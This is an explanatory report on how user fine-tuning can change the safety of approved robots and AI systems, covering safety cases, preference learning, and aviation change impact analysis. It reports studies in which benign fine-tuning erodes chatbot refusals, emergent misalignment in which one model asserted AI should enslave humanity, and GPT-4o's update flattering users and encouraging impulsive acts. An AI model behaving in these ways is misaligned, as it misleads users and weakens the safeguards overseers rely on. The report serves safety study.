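# Revalidating safety after users fine-tune deployed robots and AI systems

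## What changes when a user fine-tunes an approved system?

Machines that can injure people usually have to pass a safety assessment before they go into service. A regulator assesses airliners, an independent body assesses some medical devices, and manufacturers often assess ordinary machinery themselves. The approval is based on tests and analyses of one exact configuration of hardware, software and, if the machine contains a neural network, weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output). Engineers compare any later change against this configuration, called the approved baseline.

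A machine that learns can depart from its baseline through ordinary use. Its owner corrects a movement, demonstrates a better one or chooses between two, and the software trains on the result. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, and preference tuning is fine-tuning on a user's choices, ratings, corrections or demonstrations. It produces a configuration that nobody has tested, though to the owner it may feel like teaching the robot a few habits. A conventional machine departs from its baseline when somebody replaces a part or installs new software, and that person normally knows they have done it.

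### What the approval covers

In many industries, the argument for approval is a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on equipment safety, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Because the argument is tied to a particular application and environment, evidence that a robot arm can safely pass a cup to a seated adult in a kitchen gives little support to the claim that the same arm can safely spoon soup into the mouth of someone in a moving wheelchair. The guidance lists a new role or operating environment, along with physical modifications, as grounds for revising the case. It also calls for questioning the validity of the whole case if new evidence undermines an argument that the assessors had accepted.

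The same restriction applies to learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for building safety cases for them. The method starts by specifying the system that contains the component, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards, because a safety claim has no meaning without them.

Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specified system is right for its real use. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. Safety analysis requires the detector to find the sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. Engineers translate this into a required score for the vision model of at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, across set ranges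 of rain, fog and glare. Verification then tests the finished model on images that weren't used to train it. Validation uses expert review or simulation to examine whether a model with that score would let the car stop in time. This second check is needed because a detector can pass verification comfortably and still be dangerous if engineers chose the wrong score.

After fine-tuning, the verification results describe weights that are no longer running, and the user may have tuned the system towards a use that the specification does not cover. Repeated fine-tuning adds another problem. The method of Paterson and colleagues is mainly for models that finish learning before deployment, so that there is a fixed model to verify. A robot that trains on its owner's choices every week keeps changing, so it has no final model to verify.

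### From a setting to a full retraining

Users can alter a learning system at several depths, and the depth determines how hard it is to get back to the baseline.

| What the user alters | What changes inside | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | One value, within a range the developer fixed | Choose the old value |
| A prompt or memory | Text or stored facts that the model takes as input; the weights stay as they were | Delete the text or the entry |
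| A learned reward | The weights of a separate model that scores behaviour | Restore the old reward; anything already trained on the new one stays changed |
| An adapter | A small set of extra weights beside the frozen originals | Remove the adapter |
| The whole model (full fine-tuning) | Potentially every weight | Reload a stored copy of the originals, if anyone kept one |

Settings are the easiest changes to approve in advance. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that helps people with limited mobility to eat and drink, and that users personalise at home. If a user says that the arm should always move as fast as possible, a language model turns the request into changes to named parameters, and a separate check rejects any value outside the permitted range, which for speed is low, medium or high. Users can also add steps to the arm's routine, but only a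 pause, a wait for a gesture or a retraction. The developers chose the ranges with safety in mind, so a user who selects "high" is still inside the configuration they assessed. Because of these limits, the system could meet only 36 of the 46 types of request that care recipients raised in interviews. The ten it could not meet create some of the pressure to use deeper methods.

A prompt or a memory does not change the weights, but a user can write almost anything in it, so there is no short list of permitted values. How much it can change a robot's behaviour depends on the policy, the learned function that maps what the robot senses to what it does. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, distinguishes the ability to follow a preference without any training on preferences from the ability to follow it after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

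The best-known kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for language models. Full fine-tuning may change every number in a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), with r very small, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Subtracting BA afterwards recovers W₀, apart from rounding, but an untouched stored copy of W₀ is a better reference for a safety record. A manufacturer could therefore keep one base model and a small file for each customer. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a large language model, would take up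 about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The share of weights that a user alters is a poor guide to how much a robot's behaviour changes. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) adapted a physical robot arm to reworded instructions. An adapter with 0.04% of the trainable weights of full fine-tuning succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, and full fine-tuning succeeded in 22, too few trials for the difference to be meaningful. The depth of the change did matter in five scenes that were not in the tuning data, where the fully tuned arm had between 2 and 11 successes in 30 and the adapted one had between 11 and 23. These figures measure task success, and the next section covers how tuning affects measured safety.

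### How preference tuning works

The usual procedure goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, and training raises that score. The 2017 paper replaced the programmer's score with one inferred from a person's comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robot policies that had already learned a task from demonstrations.

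They begin by running the existing policy and recording what happens. A person then looks at pairs of recorded moments, A and B, and marks one as better or the two as equal. The next step is to fit a reward R, itself a small neural network, on the assumption that the person's choices follow this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have the same score, the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if A leads by 1 and about 0.95 if A leads by 3. Fitting adjusts R so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices the person made, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy's weights so that its behaviour gets a higher R. This can take a great many attempts, and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which uses the same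 formula, rules out one standard algorithm for real robots for that reason.

The formula uses only the difference R(A) − R(B), so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. This is awkward for safety because R has no level below which behaviour counts as unacceptable. A dangerous movement can at most score worse than some other movement, and it will do so reliably only if the comparisons made the danger apparent.

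The reward R therefore reflects only what the user was asked about, plus whatever happened to go along with it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that each comparison carries at most one bit of information. In their example, a user wants a robot to fetch a large box, but every comparison shows a large red box next to a small blue one. A reward based on "red" fits every answer, but later ranks a small red box above a large blue one. Hwang and colleagues collect a short reason with each choice, which improved the accuracy of the reward by up to 1.5 times when such coincidences no longer held. However, a reason covers only what the user thought to mention.

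More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward for a simulated feeding robot, trained on 52,326 comparisons that were labelled using a known correct reward rather than by people. The learned reward agreed with the correct one on 97.6% of held-out comparisons. But nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the face. It therefore gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the person's head than to feeding them. The policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the correct reward, a failure that an inspector would have had no reason to expect from the 97.6% agreement alone.

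Chen and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the tuned policy's actions drift from those of the original. In their experiments, it kept the robot competent at its old task. I would not treat it as a safety limit, however, because the penalty is an average over situations. A policy can stay close to the original almost everywhere and concentrate all its drift in the last few centimetres before the robot reaches somebody's face.

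Some methods don't use an explicit reward. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) compares three ways of matching a pretrained policy to one user's way of folding garments. The best known of them, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy straight from the preference data, so an inspector has no separate reward function to examine.

### The drink-serving arm

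In a hypothetical case, an assistive robot arm hands drinks to a seated person. It is approved to move at up to 0.25 metres per second near the person and must stop 0.30 metres from the face. (The figures are illustrative and come from no standard.) The software occasionally shows the user two hand-overs and prompts them to pick the better one. The user dislikes waiting and nearly always picks the quicker one. After a month, the tuned policy moves at 0.40 metres per second near the person and stops 0.15 metres from the face.

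Nobody asked the user about distance, but the quicker hand-overs may also have tended to end nearer the mouth, so that R rewarded both. The higher speed and shorter distance make each other more dangerous. An arm that failed to stop would reach the face in 1.2 seconds at the approved distance and speed, but in less than 0.4 seconds after tuning. The tuned arm also has about 2.6 times the kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed, so with the same brakes it needs about 2.6 times the distance to stop, and it has half the room.

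The user's wish is ordinary. In the interviews behind FEAST, one participant wanted the robot to work at full speed, except perhaps just before it reached the head. Another had a tracheostomy and needed to eat slowly. A choice between a fast clip and a slow one would not record the first participant's exception. Wishes also change over time. In *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Prabhakar and Billard (2022) argue that people may tolerate more risk from a robot as they grow used to it. Their position paper reports no experiment, but if they are right, a month of choosing speed may reflect familiarity more than any judgement about the hazard. They propose that robots learn each user's sense of what is safe and apply it together with the existing safety limits.

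Tuning visibly changes the arm's speed and stopping distance. But the same weights may also keep the cup level or control what the arm does when the person coughs or turns away, so tuning may affect those behaviors too.

When a user fine-tunes an approved robot, somebody must decide which safety tests to repeat. Repeating the full approval after every round of the user's choices would make personalisation impractical, but if nothing is retested, the safety case no longer describes the robot in the user's kitchen.

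Responsibility for the result is unclear because the user made the choices, the manufacturer supplied the software that turned them into weights, and a care provider may have switched the learning on. The applicable rules are also unclear. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a draft standard that covers physical contact between robots and people, excludes medical applications, so much may depend on whether the arm counts as a medical device and, in the EU, on whether the law treats the tuned arm as a new product.

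## How much does fine-tuning change safety in practice?

In experiments, the effects of fine-tuning have ranged from a clear gain in safety to an almost complete loss of it. Researchers chose the training data in nearly all of these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when an owner corrects a robot at home.

### Robot arms trained on safe demonstrations

The most detailed robot study is *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 200 household tasks for a simulated robot arm. The tasks include fetching an object from a crowded table, putting one in a drawer, handling stacked crockery, closing a container or jar before moving it, and wiping a dirty dish before pouring in food. Each task has safety rules that are separate from its goal, such as not toppling or dropping anything. A program checks the rules at every step, using positions and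 contacts in the simulation, but never stops the arm, so the arm can break a rule and still finish the task.

Peng and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models (π0.5, π0 and SmolVLA), which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They ran each model as downloaded, then fine-tuned it and ran it again. The training data were 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each task, all of which completed the task without breaking a rule. Each policy made 600 attempts in the standard scenes and 2,400 in scenes with one feature changed.

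As downloaded, the policies completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. After tuning, they completed between 7.5% and 29.8% without breaking a rule. Yet the overall rate of violations fell for only one of the three (standard scenes, before → after tuning):

| Policy | Attempts in which the arm touched a task object | Share of those attempts that broke a rule | Share of all attempts that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
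| π0.5 | 41.3% → 83.7% | 54.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
| π0 | 56.3% → 95.8% | 29.6% → 24.8% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 33.0% → 88.7% | 51.2% → 42.1% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. The monitoring program counts a violation only after the arm has touched a task object, which Peng and colleagues call engaging, so much of the apparent safety of the untuned policies came from arms that never engaged. For π0, the calculation is 0.563 × 0.296 = 0.167 before tuning and 0.958 × 0.248 = 0.238 afterwards. The risk in each engaged attempt fell by about a sixth, but the arm engaged 70% more often, so violations rose overall. With π0.5, engagement doubled but the risk fell by more than 60%, so the total fell.

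The effect of tuning differed between types of task, which an average would not show. π0 broke a rule in 100 of its 600 attempts before tuning and in 143 afterwards, and 39 of the extra 43 came from the drawer and dirty-dish tasks. At the drawer, the untuned arm engaged in only 12 of 105 attempts but broke a rule in 10 of those 12. The tuned arm engaged in all 105 and broke a rule in 33. Tuning therefore cut the share of engaged attempts in which the arm broke a rule from 83% to 31%, but more than tripled the number. With the dirty dish, both the share and the number rose, from 12 of 44 engaged attempts before tuning to 28 of 69 afterwards.

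Unlike these untuned policies, an approved robot could already do its job. Fine-tuning could hardly double its engagement, so a change in the risk per attempt would matter more. The total risk could still rise if an owner who liked the tuned robot used it more often.

The training data were also close to ideal, because a program had checked them for rule violations. A household's own corrections would not have had that check. Even so, between 6% and 21% of the tuned policies' successful attempts broke a rule. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't reliably help. As Peng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations for each drawer task from 8 to 40, π0.5's violation rate among engaged attempts went from 34.9% to 32.4%, then 41.9%, then 29.9%.

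The gains were also fragile. Replacing words in the instruction with synonyms cut SmolVLA's safe completions at the crowded table from 44 of 165 to 2. π0.5 safely completed 21 of 78 jar tasks in the standard scenes and none when the objects were moved to another part of the table.

Peng and colleagues then ran three of the tuned policies on a physical arm, with 30 attempts in each of 12 conditions matched to simulated ones. Safe completion in simulation correlated strongly with safe completion on the real arm (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation for the violation rate was only 0.09. Some of that gap may come from measurement, since an operator judged the real attempts and the scenes matched only approximately. Still, a manufacturer could rely on such a simulation more for choosing between two tuned versions than for predicting how often either would knock something over.

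### What robot policies forget

Developers usually make a vision-language-action model by taking a model that answers questions about images and training it on recordings of robot movements. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data wipes out earlier abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, scored 88.87% on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, but only 0.04% after training on robot movements alone. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right. A score near zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions during training did not prevent the loss.

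A model in this state may still move an arm competently, but the danger is that it reacts to the wrong things. *MAPS* (2025) collects evidence that policies tuned on actions attend to irrelevant parts of the image and are oversensitive to the background and to how an instruction is phrased. This fits what happened to SmolVLA when Peng and colleagues changed a few words.

Developers have several ways to limit forgetting. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, trace it to the mismatch between the internet data used to train the original model and the robot data used to fine-tune it. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, so a low-rank adapter can learn them with very little change to the original model. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) repairs the damage afterwards by merging weights, with no further training. For policies tuned by reinforcement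 learning, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as particularly a problem when the training signal is narrow compared with everything the policy can do. A month of one person's choices between faster and slower hand-overs is an example of a very narrow signal.

These results are about general abilities, and most concern the developer's original conversion of a model into a robot policy, which is a far bigger change than an owner's tuning. Few studies directly measure whether an owner's corrections erase a specific safety behavior, such as pausing when someone coughs.

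### Chatbots tuned on harmless data

There is much more evidence on language models, because developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and testers can count the refusals. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi, Zeng and colleagues with first showing the problem in 2023. After they fine-tuned a leading model on a standard set of instructions and answers with no harmful examples, it complied with more harmful requests. Since then, researchers have mostly studied how large the effect is and what it depends on.

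Seth and colleagues took four small models and trained adapters for them on up to five kinds of harmless data, going through each dataset once. They then averaged the share of harmful requests that each model refused across seven tests. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Refused before tuning | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
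| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused less often than before. The subject of the training data did not reliably predict the size of the drop. Tuning on code barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance, but a drop of 64.5 percentage points is hard to explain that way. The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on the test. Llama-3.1-8B tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

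Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can be enough to make a model much less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, raised the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%. With an adapter trained on the same 100 examples, the share was only 2.4%, but with 5,000 examples it reached 44.8%. Qwen2.5-7B also lost most of its refusals under full fine-tuning, but with an adapter trained on 5,000 examples, its share was 9.1%, only slightly above its original 7.3%.

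The full-tuning figures probably overstate what a careful developer would see. Guo and colleagues trained on the data five times, and Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 training examples, it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who checked general performance would notice damage on that scale. The adapter results are more worrying because the damage would be harder to notice this way. The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples lost only about three points on MMLU, while its unsafe answers rose sevenfold.

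In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest harm from ordinary harmless data. They argue that the harm depends on whether training teaches a model to answer requests it would previously have refused. By contrast, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports harmful compliance of up to 87.12% in models that process sound, but the researchers had specially filtered the harmless recordings, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to typical use.

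People with harmless aims seldom ask a chatbot for anything dangerous, and many would never notice that it had stopped refusing, but fine-tuning can harm them in other ways. In one of Seth and colleagues' case studies, a model was fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit assessments. Its scores for decision quality improved, and its refusals on a general test fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about fair lending, however, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification was already high at 66.7% before tuning and rose to 95.8%. Refusals on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero. The percentages fit a test of only about 24 prompts, so the fall in refusals may amount to two answers. The rise in biased justifications is larger and harder to dismiss, and an assessor who repeated only the general test would have missed it.

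### How well repairs hold

Guo and colleagues found that lost refusals were easy to restore. After a model was tuned on 100 ordinary examples, training it on 10 examples of safe behaviour brought the share of unsafe answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. Other abilities mostly survived, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Refusals seem to be easy to restore because tuning overrides them without erasing them. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing over complying.

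Results from one model don't always carry over to another, though. Seth and colleagues compared many published repairs and defences under the same conditions. A small group worked fairly consistently, but several methods meant to protect a model during training barely improved on no protection, and left refusal rates at 22% or lower when applied to other model families. The strength of a repair also matters. One clinical assistant's refusal rate on one test had dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%. A carefully adjusted repair raised it to 72.0% in about four seconds, but a different repair, applied at full strength, cut it to 13.5% and damaged the model's medical knowledge.

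Even a successful repair does not recreate the approved baseline. The best repair for the code-tuned Llama-3.2-3B raised its refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above the 78.1% it had before fine-tuning. That could be an improvement, or it could mean the model now refuses reasonable requests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that the model became misaligned on unrelated questions and, in one answer, asserted that AI should enslave humanity.

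*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, but emergent misalignment can appear in answers to ordinary questions, so it threatens harmless users more directly. It occurs across model families and sizes, even with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest low-rank adapter. Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on narrow data has such broad effects.

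Fine-tuning can have a large effect on safety. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7% after tuning on risky financial data. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the untuned model's internal activity to partly predict which questions would elicit misaligned answers after tuning.

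The experiments used training data that was narrow in subject and bad in content. Most people don't set out to teach a model bad advice, but they might do it without noticing. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes models tuned on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Harmful advice shifted the models much further towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests than correct advice did. The change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would not have shown it. An owner who only skimmed the training data could also miss the harmful answers that caused it.

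So far, preventing misalignment during fine-tuning has worked better than correcting it afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 27.7% of a tuned model's answers were misaligned. Blocking a particular set of internal directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. This method requires control over the training process and knowledge of which directions to block. The tuned Llama-3.3-70B still gave misaligned answers 20.8% to 24.2% of the time after researchers steered its internal activity towards honesty. Further training on harmless data may not fully remove misalignment either. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), it lowered one answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55.

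All these models produce text. Whether careless demonstrations of one chore would make a robot careless at others is an open question.

### The GPT-4o update

In one well-documented failure involving real users' preferences, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the failure.

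The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of a user's earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases.

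The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Automated behaviour tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update.

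The user trial was badly suited to catching flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If users tend to rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will also look better in the trial. The same could happen with a tuned robot if its maker judged each update by whether the owner liked it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking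 a release.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. The company also pooled ratings from many people, whereas a personal robot would learn from one household. But the raters were ordinary users who had no wish to make the model unsafe, and most of the laboratory studies did not involve such users. OpenAI recovered quickly because it was monitoring the model in use and still had the old version to restore.

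### When tuning makes a system safer

Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safer, and it is how chatbots learn to refuse requests. Guo and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers from 6.2% to zero by training it on 256 safety examples. When they then fully fine-tuned that safer model on 100 ordinary examples, unsafe answers rose to 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra safety training.

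Studies that cover many tuned models find that some become safer and others less safe. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports no consistent overall effect on safety from adapters and similar methods. Gemma models became less safe in all 11 hazard categories, Llama models were the most stable, and Qwen models gave mixed results. This only partly agrees with Seth and colleagues, who found the largest loss of safety in a Llama model, so choosing a model from a stable family doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe after tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests language models as controllers for a care robot and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical tuning. The UltraMedical models became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

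The content of the training data explains part of the difference. Every demonstration in ManiGuard showed a task done without a violation, and the examples that restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models showed the refusals those models had lost. Everyday instructions and patient consultations can be harmless yet contain no examples of the safe behaviour a developer wants to keep. What the model could do before fine-tuning also matters. The robot policies in ManiGuard could barely do their tasks, so they had little safe behaviour to lose, whereas the chatbots had already learned to refuse. The amount of training seems to matter too, since the adapters held up after 100 examples but weakened after 5,000.

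In all these respects, the drink-serving arm in the first section is more like the chatbots than the arms in ManiGuard. It starts with approved behaviors that it could lose, its owner's choices favor speed, and the training continues for months. A manufacturer could mix checked demonstrations of safe hand-overs into every round of tuning. The results on repair give some reason to think this would help, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested it alongside tuning to an individual owner's preferences.

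## How do engineers work out what a change has affected?

Before engineers can choose which tests to repeat, they have to work out what the change has affected. This is called change impact analysis. They start with the approved baseline and a description of the change, and produce a list of the parts, claims and tests that need another look. The affected area is usually larger than the change. AIA (2022), a US aerospace trade body, describes the preferred approach as setting out the direct changes first, then the areas that nobody plans to change but that may still be affected.

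### The procedure for aircraft software

Aviation has detailed written instructions for working out what a change has affected. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an order to staff of the US aviation regulator, covered this in two chapters dating from 2003. The chapters build on a rule in DO-178B, an industry standard for airborne software, that developers must reverify every change and every area it affects.

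Developers describe the change, then use the project's records to trace which requirements, design decisions, code and test procedures are connected with the altered item. They also look for effects that those records may not show. They analyze data flow to see whether other components will now receive different values, and control flow to see whether components will run in a different order or under different conditions. They also confirm that enough memory remains and that every task still finishes on time.

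Suppose a programmer adds a smoothing filter to an aircraft's altitude reading. The pilot's display code stays the same, but the display is affected because the altitude it receives now lags slightly behind the true one. The filter also takes up processor time, so a fuel-monitoring task on the same processor is affected if it may now miss its deadline, even though it never uses the altitude. A cabin-lighting controller on a separate computer, with no connection to any of these, is unaffected.

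The FAA treated software as unaffected if nobody had changed it and analyses of control flow, data flow, memory and timing found no effect on it. Such software could keep its existing approval. An unchanged but affected component, like the altitude display, needed new tests of its connections and of the functions concerned, but developers might not have to measure again how thoroughly the tests exercised its internal code. ARP4754B, a newer guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, has similar categories. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the guideline classifies each element as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected, and sets the development work for each category.

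Developers then choose the regression tests, which can range from a test of one software module to a test flight. They also write new tests if the change adds a function or the old tests were inadequate. The FAA gave examples of changes that could harm safety, including ones that left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time in reserve, reduced a safety margin, or increased the pilot's workload.

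### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

A change classed as minor needs the least attention from the regulator, which saves the developer a lot of work. The FAA required developers to base this classification on the impact analysis, not on "metrics or a count of lines of code". Line counts can mislead because altering one digit in a limit can change how an aircraft flies, while rewriting thousands of lines that format maintenance messages may not affect flight at all.

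One of the FAA's examples of a minor change was a new gain (how strongly a controller reacts to an error) within a range that the developer had already tested. Even then, the easier route was not available if the system had caused trouble in service or if its use had changed. A new use could undo an approval even if the software had not changed. The FAA's example was an air data computer approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet and then installed in a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet.

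The written rule about counting lines is no longer in force. It appeared in a chapter on older systems, which the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted along with eleven others. The FAA explained that it had either covered the deleted topics in two newer circulars or removed them. One circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls for a change impact analysis when a developer modifies older approved software. The other, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), gives a shorter list of things to examine and presents it as good practice, not as guidance. The FAA lists both as active. They don't repeat the warning about lines of code, but they also don't offer size as a substitute for analysis.

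The old rule also works well for neural networks. The robot-arm experiment in the first section showed that even a tiny adapter can change how well a robot does a task. A manufacturer who called a change minor because it altered few weights would be making the mistake the FAA ruled out.

### Following a change through a safety case

Engineers can trace a change through a safety case in much the same way, by following the links between claims and evidence. Kelly and McDermid developed a method for this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, after talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineers' safety cases were long, and a harmless-looking change could undermine a claim many pages away.

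Kelly and McDermid draw the safety argument as a tree. The top claim, for example that a control system is safe, depends on narrower claims, which depend on evidence such as test results. Assumptions and operating limits appear beside the claims they qualify. When something changes, the engineer marks the item that the change calls into question and follows its links. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads up to every claim that relies on it. Doubt about an assumption spreads to the claim beside it and to all the claims below, which inherit the assumption, and can spread further from there.

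These rules are designed to flag too many claims, so an engineer then decides which ones the change has damaged. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the full consequences of the change. To repair the argument, the engineer can weaken a requirement, restrict the conditions of use or find new evidence. The repair may damage other parts of the argument, so it needs its own impact analysis.

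Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer that must respond to a problem in a nuclear reactor within 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence support the claim that it will: an analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. If someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool, the 2.7-second claim is in doubt, and the 5-second claim that rests on it may be too. But the test result still supports the 5-second claim with plenty of time to spare, so the engineers can correct the tool and run the analysis again. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would update the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second claim unchanged. Kelly and McDermid compare this margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs damage that would otherwise reach the claims above.

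The tree may not show that one piece of evidence was calculated from another, so engineers have to track those links separately. Changes can also be hard to notice. Kelly and McDermid describe train drivers who hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it by habit. Nobody has altered the train, but the safety case's assumption that drivers would respond to the buzzer no longer holds. An owner who gets used to a robot and stops watching it closely would undermine a similar assumption.

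### The Boeing 737 MAX

Impact analysis can fail badly when the people doing it have an outdated description of the change. The 737 MAX was an updated version of an approved aircraft, the 737 NG. Its new features included MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and later modified it for flight at low speed with the nose high. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In its covering letter, the chair says MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

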